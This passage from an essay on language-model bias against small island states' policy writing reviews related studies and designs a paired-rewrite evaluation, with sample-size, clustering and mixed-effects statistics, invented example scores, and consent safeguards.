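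That could be the most useful lesson for small states. A ministry with two web staff may put fewer of its policies online, and improving how models handle English would not fix that. This is an inference, because all six countries have large or fairly large administrations and none is a SIDS. Cole and colleagues also did not compare two versions of the same policy text, so their results can't separate the effect of a country's wording from that of its policies' content.

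The pilot cost only €447 to run, which would make such a system attractive to international organisations. The researchers recommend that people keep checking the results.

### Coding national climate pledges

*Large language models in climate and sustainability policy* (Larosa, Hoyas and colleagues, 2025) applies models to documents closer to island governments' main concerns, the pledges that countries submit under the Paris Agreement. The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.0 to link each paragraph to the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, such as clean water or gender equality, and to judge whether the paragraph described risks or opportunities for climate action. They then mapped the results by country.

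No set of correctly labelled pledges existed for testing the models, so the researchers checked the output by hand and acknowledged the limits of doing so. Without labels, nobody can measure whether a model codes Tonga's pledge as accurately as Germany's. If a country's pledge appears gloomy on the map, the pledge may be gloomy or the model may have misjudged its tone.

Even preparing the files can affect countries differently. To remove captions and page headings, the team used a list of English, French and Spanish words such as "figure", "tableau" and "página". Andorra's pledge labelled its charts "Gráfico", which was not on the list. Neither was "Tabela", the Portuguese word for a table, so captions in a Portuguese document from Cabo Verde or São Tomé and Príncipe could have stayed in the text. Their effect would probably be small, but it would come from the word list rather than from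 how well the model understands Portuguese.

### Whose points survive in a summary

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined whose opinions models leave out of summaries. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI is changing life, and asked them whether they thought theirs was a minority view. When models summarised all 1,000 opinions on a question, every model represented the minority opinions less well than the rest.

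This result is about the content of opinions rather than writing style, since people with unusual opinions don't necessarily write in an unusual way. It is also partly expected, because a short summary of public opinion should give more space to common views. Summarising this way is riskier in a negotiation that depends on consensus, where one delegation's objection can matter more than fifty statements of support.

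Island states may also be undercounted because they often speak through alliances. If a model judges the importance of a point by how many documents mention it, a joint statement from dozens of governments may count for no more than a statement from one. The European Union also submits joint statements, so this doesn't only affect small countries. One precaution would be to tell the model how many states each document represents.

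Models may also favour certain kinds of argument. *DOCKET* (2026) compared public comments on proposed US regulations with comments written by models. About 60% of the models' points concerned procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and only 0.8% of the models' points drew on personal experience. The paper argues that a summarising tool with the same tendency would give officials "what the median lawyer would have said". That is plausible, but the figures come from comments that models wrote, and a model summarising other people's comments can draw on the experiences described in them.

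The policy-monitoring study offers some support for the concern. When GPT-4o described a policy's aims from its web pages, it tended to list steps for carrying the policy out, while the national experts described its broader purpose. The two accounts of a policy's objectives had no overlap in about 36% of cases, though the judge was another copy of GPT-4o. A summary of a relocation plan could likewise list the permits and deadlines accurately but omit why the village has to move.

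The tone of a summary can depend on the country it describes. *From Charts to Fair Narratives* (2025) found that models tended to use more positive language when describing charts about high-income countries. In one case, a model presented Switzerland's ups and downs as progress and South Sudan's as a crisis. The governments' writing styles could not have caused this, because the input was a chart. Adding an encouraging sentence to the prompt made the descriptions of low-income countries more positive. The same fix would be risky with a government's submission, since a model told to be positive might also soften a complaint.

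## How to measure the gap on real policy documents

Nobody appears to have given a model an island government's document in two voices and compared the answers. A small team could do this with about 200 extracts and some paid writers from the region. The quantity to measure is the change in accuracy when only the voice changes:

voice effect = accuracy with the restyled text − accuracy with the original

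The facts, questions, model and settings must be the same for the original text and the rewrite. A positive result means that the model answers better when the text is rewritten without its island voice. Claims are part of a political voice, so removing the voice could remove them too. The writers may change sentence structure, word choice, metaphors and greetings, but they must keep every claim, including any about who is to blame.

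### Why comparing documents as they stand misleads

One way to measure the gap is to ask a model similar questions about a Fijian plan and a New Zealand one. These invented scores show how this comparison could go wrong.

| Content | Island voice | Standard voice |
|---|---|---|
| Island state's documents | 84% | 87% |
| Other countries' documents | 90% | 92% |

A team that tested only the unaltered documents would get the 84% and the 92%, a gap of 8 points. Restyling the island documents in the standard voice closes 3 of those points. The other 5 remain, so they come from the content, such as unfamiliar institutions, denser detail or harder questions. Reporting all 8 points as bias against island writing would overstate the effect of voice almost threefold. The raw gap can also understate that effect. If the island documents were shorter and simpler, the gap could be zero even though restyling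 them would raise accuracy by 3 points.

The team can also use the same scores to split the gap slightly differently. Rewriting the other countries' documents in an island voice lowers the score by 2 points, which leaves 6 points for content. An island voice may lower scores more when the content is also unfamiliar, but the team would need about 20,000 questions on each kind of content to confirm a one-point difference. It should publish both figures and not read much into the difference.

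### Choosing the documents and questions

The sample should cover states and genres evenly, or the states that publish the most online would dominate it. It could include six extracts per genre from each of twelve states that write in English. With three genres (ministry plans, leaders' speeches and community submissions), that makes 216 extracts. If each is 600 words long, the writers would have about 130,000 words to restyle. The UN General Debate Corpus could supply the speeches. Each extract also needs a counterpart from a larger or richer country, in the same genre and on the same subject.

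Recent documents are safer to test on than old ones because they are less likely to be in a model's training data. If the training data included the original, the model may recall answers from its exact wording. The restyled version would then seem harder than it is, which could hide a real voice effect.

Each extract gets ten questions that a careful reader can answer from the text alone. They might cover who must approve a sea wall, whether the minister may or must act, and how strongly the government objects to a proposal. For a few questions, the right answer should be that the text doesn't say, to catch models that invent commitments. The questions should not copy phrases from either version of the extract, since that would make that version easier.

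The team can give the questions, without the extracts, to a model that is not being tested and replace any it answers correctly. The team should not drop questions later based on whether a tested model got them right or wrong in one version, because that would bring back the selection problem in Pan and colleagues' filtered scores.

### Rewriting in both directions

Former civil servants and newspaper editors from the region would rewrite each island extract in the style of, say, a British ministry, and each counterpart in the style of an island ministry. They are better suited to this than a language model, whose personas reflect learned associations about how a group writes.

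Names, figures, words of obligation and the order of the provisions should stay the same. *SCHEDBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow written constraints when making schedules, found that reordering the constraints affected the results more clearly than rephrasing them.

Rewriting in both directions also guards against effects of the rewriting itself. Suppose the island voice lowers accuracy by v points, and rewriting lowers it by r points because it introduces small errors. Island documents are rewritten into the standard voice, so their measured effect is v − r. The other documents are rewritten into the island voice, so their measured effect is v + r. The average of the two is v, provided that the voice lowers accuracy equally for both kinds of content. With the scores above, the average is (3 + 2) ÷ 2 = 2.5 points.

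#### Checking that the meaning survived

Truong and colleagues used two language models to check that their rewritten passages still contained the answers. The models agreed about 85% of the time, and the researchers used the disputed cases to set error bars. The check removed different questions for different personas, so they had to adjust the scores for difficulty. Dropping a faulty question from both versions avoids that problem.

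People should check policy text as well. Two readers answer the questions from the original, and two others answer them from the rewrite. If the pairs disagree about what the text says, the writer revises the rewrite or the team drops the question. The readers' scores also help interpret the models' scores. If people also score lower on one version, that version is probably just less clear. If they score lower on island documents in both versions, the questions about those documents are probably harder.

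### Separating the effect of voice from noise

Models change some answers after any rewording, and often even when the text is unchanged. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with 919 medical cases in *Compared to What?*. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when the researchers switched the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence. The difference was too small to rule out chance, so the 14.9% figure is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

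The researchers then repeated an earlier study that reported models were sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. When they used paraphrases as the comparison, only 5 of 120 statistical tests still found a significant effect. The method can find real bias, however. It detected a small but clear effect of gender when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

A test of policy text needs two such baselines, a repeated run with the unchanged document and a neutral paraphrase, in which a regional writer rewords the document but keeps its island style. The paraphrase should change about as many words as the restyling does, because larger edits tend to change more answers. Yang and colleagues matched the two amounts of change to within half a percentage point where they could.

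The invented results below start from the island originals, on which the model scored 84%.

| New version | Answers that turn right | Answers that turn wrong | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, second run | 4% | 4% | 84% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 5% | 6% | 83% |
| Standard voice | 8% | 5% | 87% |

Restyling changes 13% of the answers and paraphrasing changes 11%, so the number of changes alone barely distinguishes them. Unlike paraphrasing, restyling mostly turns wrong answers into right ones. Since paraphrasing lowered accuracy by a point, the better estimate of the voice effect is restyled accuracy minus paraphrased accuracy, or 87 − 83 = 4 points.

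Published results disagree about how much paraphrasing matters. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that it lowered accuracy on a set of maths problems by 3.3 to 6.4 points, depending on the model. Some of the paraphrases may have introduced mistakes, but a loss that large could hide the effect of voice or be mistaken for it. In *SCHEDBench*, most models' results changed no more after a paraphrase than when the software used different random numbers. A team therefore has to measure the effect of paraphrasing on its own documents.

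#### Checking that the test can find an effect

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) followed a practice from laboratory science and tested the method on known cases. Kaplan trained models on known proportions of harmful advice to find out how small a change in behaviour the method could detect. A policy test could apply a similar check by including extracts in everyday dialect, which lowered accuracy in earlier studies, or deliberately misspelled extracts like those Yang used for calibration in *The Dialect Tax*. If the test missed a loss on these extracts, finding no loss on official prose would be weak evidence that there was none.

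Kaplan also found that one model's harmful training barely affected its answers when it reasoned first, but clearly affected them when reasoning was off. That result concerns behaviour rather than accuracy, but it is a good reason to test policy text with reasoning on and off, since officials may use either setting.

### Grading, and three separate scores

People should grade at least a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them or which version of the document it was given. An answer may still reveal the version by repeating the document's phrasing, so the team should agree beforehand on what counts as correct.

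Using a model as the only grader is risky because it may be biased toward standard prose and score answers based on the restyled text too highly. Kaplan argues that an AI judge's faults mostly cancel out when it rates the same model before and after a change, but this bias would not cancel out here.

The team should score three tasks separately:

- **Search:** The team adds one version at a time to a large collection and records how often the right passage is among the top five results.
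- **Comprehension:** The model receives the right passage directly and answers the questions.
- **Judgement:** The model rates the text, for example for professionalism or as a grant application, and then summarises and improves it. Regional readers check which complaints, commitments and local terms survive.

Small losses in search and comprehension add up. Suppose a search finds the right passage 90% of the time for the island version and 94% for the restyled one. Given the passage, the model answers 84% of questions correctly for the island version and 87% for the restyled one. If it never answers correctly without the passage, its overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.84 = 76% for the island version and 0.94 × 0.87 = 82% for the restyled one. A team that measured only the final answers would find the 6-point gap but not know that more than half of it came from search.

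### How many questions the test needs

Since each question comes with two versions of the same text, the right analysis is the McNemar test, which ignores questions with the same result in both versions. If voice made no difference, the remaining answers should be equally likely to change in either direction, as Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) explain in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. With b answers that turn wrong in the island voice and c that turn right, the test statistic is:

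z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level, meaning chance alone would produce a value that extreme about one time in 20.

Suppose that 8% of answers turn wrong in the island voice and 5% turn right, a net loss of 3 points. With 300 questions, b is 24 and c is 15, so z = 9 ÷ √39 = 1.4, which is not significant. A study of that size would detect the effect only about 30% of the time. When it did, it would exaggerate the effect, because a loss must reach about 4 points to be significant with 300 questions. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warns that undersized experiments are common in language research, and that their significant results may exaggerate the true effect or even reverse it.

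The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool, uses a formula published by R. J. Connor in 1987. If d is the share of answers that change in either direction and δ is the net loss, the number of questions is:

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²)]² ÷ δ²

Here d = 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13 and δ = 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03, so:

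n = [1.96 × 0.3606 + 0.84 × 0.3593]² ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 1,130

Lachin (1992), in *Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test*, compared several such formulas and found Connor's fairly accurate, with a slight tendency to overestimate the number of pairs needed.

#### Ten questions about one document are not ten independent tests

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but ten questions about one speech share its style, its subject and any flaws in its rewrite. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that on a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the margin of error for a model's score tripled once the analysis accounted for questions sharing a passage. The effect should be smaller here, because comparing two versions of a document cancels out much of its general difficulty.

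Health researchers have the same problem when they study several patients from one clinic. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the standard correction, the design effect, by which researchers multiply the sample size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this test, m is the number of questions per document and ρ is the correlation between their differences. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the test needs about 2,150 questions. The 216 extracts would supply 2,160.

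| Questions per extract | Total questions | Extracts to rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,130 | 1,130 |
| 5 | 1,580 | 317 |
| 10 | 2,150 | 215 |
| 20 | 3,280 | 164 |

Rewriting probably costs more than writing questions, so ten questions per extract is a reasonable compromise. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. If it were 0.2, the test would need about 3,170 questions from 317 extracts, so the team should run a pilot with 20 or 30 documents before it hires writers for the rest.

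The final analysis must allow for grouping too. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, a study of how well relatives answer health questions for patients, uses a version of the McNemar test that does this. In the policy test, the team would calculate each document's net loss, D, by subtracting the answers that turned right from those that turned wrong and dividing by the number of questions. The adjusted statistic is:

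χ² = (sum of all D)² ÷ (sum of all D²)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. *Sample size and power for McNemar's test with clustered data* (Gonen, 2004) gives more exact ways to plan the sample size for this kind of test.

#### Cheaper ways to reduce noise

Running a model several times takes much less work than rewriting more documents. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, a difference between two models had to be about 11 points to be significant in the simplest analysis. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated runs cut that to between 2 and 4 points.

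The gain for policy documents would be smaller. Suppose that 8% of answers change between identical runs, as in the invented results above. Averaging five runs of each version would lower the requirement from 2,150 questions to about 1,580, or from 215 extracts to 158. The reduction is limited because repeated runs cannot remove differences between documents. Miller advises against turning down a model's randomness setting, because this changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the overall noise.

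The team should also decide in advance which result matters most. Several models, three scores and three genres would produce dozens of comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models in pairs. Five of the 15 differences seemed significant, but only three were still significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

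Free software can do much of this. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes one such package, which runs on a laptop and can compare paired scores, account for grouped questions and correct for multiple comparisons.

### Analysing states, documents and questions together

The McNemar test gives one answer for one model. A mixed-effects model, which is a statistical method and not a language model, can analyse all the results at once. It has fixed effects, the differences that researchers want to measure, and random effects, which allow for the fact that some documents, questions and states are harder than others. For this test, it could be:

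ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × voice + c × content + state + document + question

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds. Voice is 1 for standard and 0 for island. Content is 1 for documents from other countries and 0 for documents from island states. The numbers b and c are the effects of voice and content, a is the starting level, and the last three terms are the random effects. A study of several language models would add a term for each model.

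Odds also help explain the one-point difference in the first table. On island content, the standard voice raises the odds of a correct answer from 84:16 to 87:13, or from 5.25 to 6.69, an increase of 27%. On other content, it raises them from 90:10 to 92:8, or from 9 to 11.5, an increase of 28%. By this measure, voice matters about equally for both kinds of content. The gain in points is smaller for the other countries' documents only because the model made fewer mistakes on them to begin with.

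Leaving out a random effect can make results look more or less precise than they are. Romanou and colleagues used a mixed-effects model for the exam questions in *INCLUDE-2.0* and explain that without random effects, the analysis would treat related answers as independent and overstate its precision. Mandujano Reyes found the opposite error when comparing language models on 1,497 questions grouped by subject. With a term for subject but none for individual questions, the standard error of a difference was 1.57 points. Adding the question term cut it to 1.30, because the analysis could then account for every model having answered the same questions. The policy test therefore needs terms for both documents and questions.

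According to *DEPART* (2026), a study of how fairly models handle different languages, these methods are standard in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses a similar model to analyse right and wrong answers to maths problems in several languages.

The effect of voice may also differ between states, and an average could hide this. Restyling might make Samoan documents easier for models and Jamaican ones harder, leaving an average effect near zero. *DEPART* had this problem with the effect of splitting words into more tokens, which went in different directions for different models, so the study estimated it separately for each model. With only 12 states, a policy test could detect only large differences between them.

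### Finding the questions that cause the trouble

Differential item functioning, a method from educational testing, helps identify which questions contribute to a gap. A question functions differently if equally able test-takers from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. In the policy test, the language models are the test-takers, and the comparison is between the two versions of each question's text.

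The simplest version gives each language model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model with an ability of 2 has an 82% chance of answering a question with a difficulty of 0.5. If the difficulty rises to 1.0 when the text is in the island voice, the chance falls to 73%. Questions whose difficulty rises much more than the others' are worth examining. Developers would know what to fix if, for example, many of these questions depended on the Bahamian use of "could" for "can".

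In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied the method to translated benchmarks, using about 100 language models. They put the languages on a common scale using the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, then tested whether each remaining question was unusually hard or easy in translation. They traced the differences between languages to particular questions that became harder or easier in translation, rather than to an effect of each language as a whole. Two voices within standard English should produce fewer such shifts.

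The method needs answers from many language models, which are hard for a small team to collect. One hundred models answering 2,150 questions in two versions would produce 430,000 answers. Dhar and colleagues managed more than that by using open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, but the questions that are hard for small models may differ from those that are hard for the commercial models officials use. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes systematic use of this method on language models as still nascent.

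A flagged question isn't necessarily unfair. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) examined 42,180 questions from American school exams and found that many of the words linked to group differences belonged to topics the exams were supposed to cover. Likewise, comparing island documents with others might flag every question about "loss and damage", a legitimate subject. Comparing the same document in two voices mostly avoids this problem, because the subject stays the same.

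### Which results would favour each view

The main questions need no outside knowledge, so they are a poor test of whether models lack facts about small states. The team should add one or two questions per extract that depend on a local fact, and ask them with and without an explanatory note, as in the Tuvalu example.

| View | Results that would favour it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
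| Unfamiliar wording lowers accuracy | Restyled text scores higher than the neutral paraphrase, even when both come with notes | Restyling changes accuracy no more than paraphrasing does |
| Models lack knowledge | Notes raise accuracy by a similar amount in both voices | Accuracy stays low with the notes |
| Models judge or rewrite unfairly | Comprehension is equal, but the island version gets lower ratings or its summaries lose more complaints and local terms | Ratings and summaries are much the same for both versions |

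More than one view could be right, because a model might misread community submissions because of their wording, lack the facts behind ministry plans, and strip the imagery from speeches. The team should therefore publish results by genre. Each genre would have only about 720 questions, though, which is too few to detect a 3-point effect reliably.

If the test finds no difference, the team should state how large an effect it could have missed, as Kaplan recommends. With 2,150 questions and the assumptions above, the margin of error would be about 2 points either way. A measured difference of zero would rule out the 3-point effect in the example but not a loss of 1 point.

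### Consent and regional control

A government's published plan is open to anyone, but if a rewritten plan or prime minister's speech got online without a label, readers might mistake it for the original. Every rewrite should therefore carry a notice saying so in the text itself, not just in the file name.

Community submissions need more care. A fisher who replied to a harbour consultation did not agree to take part in an AI experiment, and in a village of 200 people, removing her name may not hide who she is. The team should ask for permission, explain which companies would receive the text, and let people withdraw. It can use an open model on a local computer for replies that shouldn't leave the country, although the results may not apply to commercial chatbots.

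A regional institution such as the University of the South Pacific or the University of the West Indies could hold the documents and decide who may use them. It should keep some of the questions private. Otherwise, developers could train models on the answers and raise their scores without improving how the models handle other island documents.

People from the region should also help design the test. Outsiders may mistake a consultant's style for a national one, or remove a greeting that officials consider essential. Before the main test, a paid panel of drafters and residents from several states could review samples and judge whether the "island" versions sound like real documents and whether the restyled ones have lost anything important. If the panel rejects a rewrite, the team should revise it or leave it out, even if it passed every check of factual meaning.
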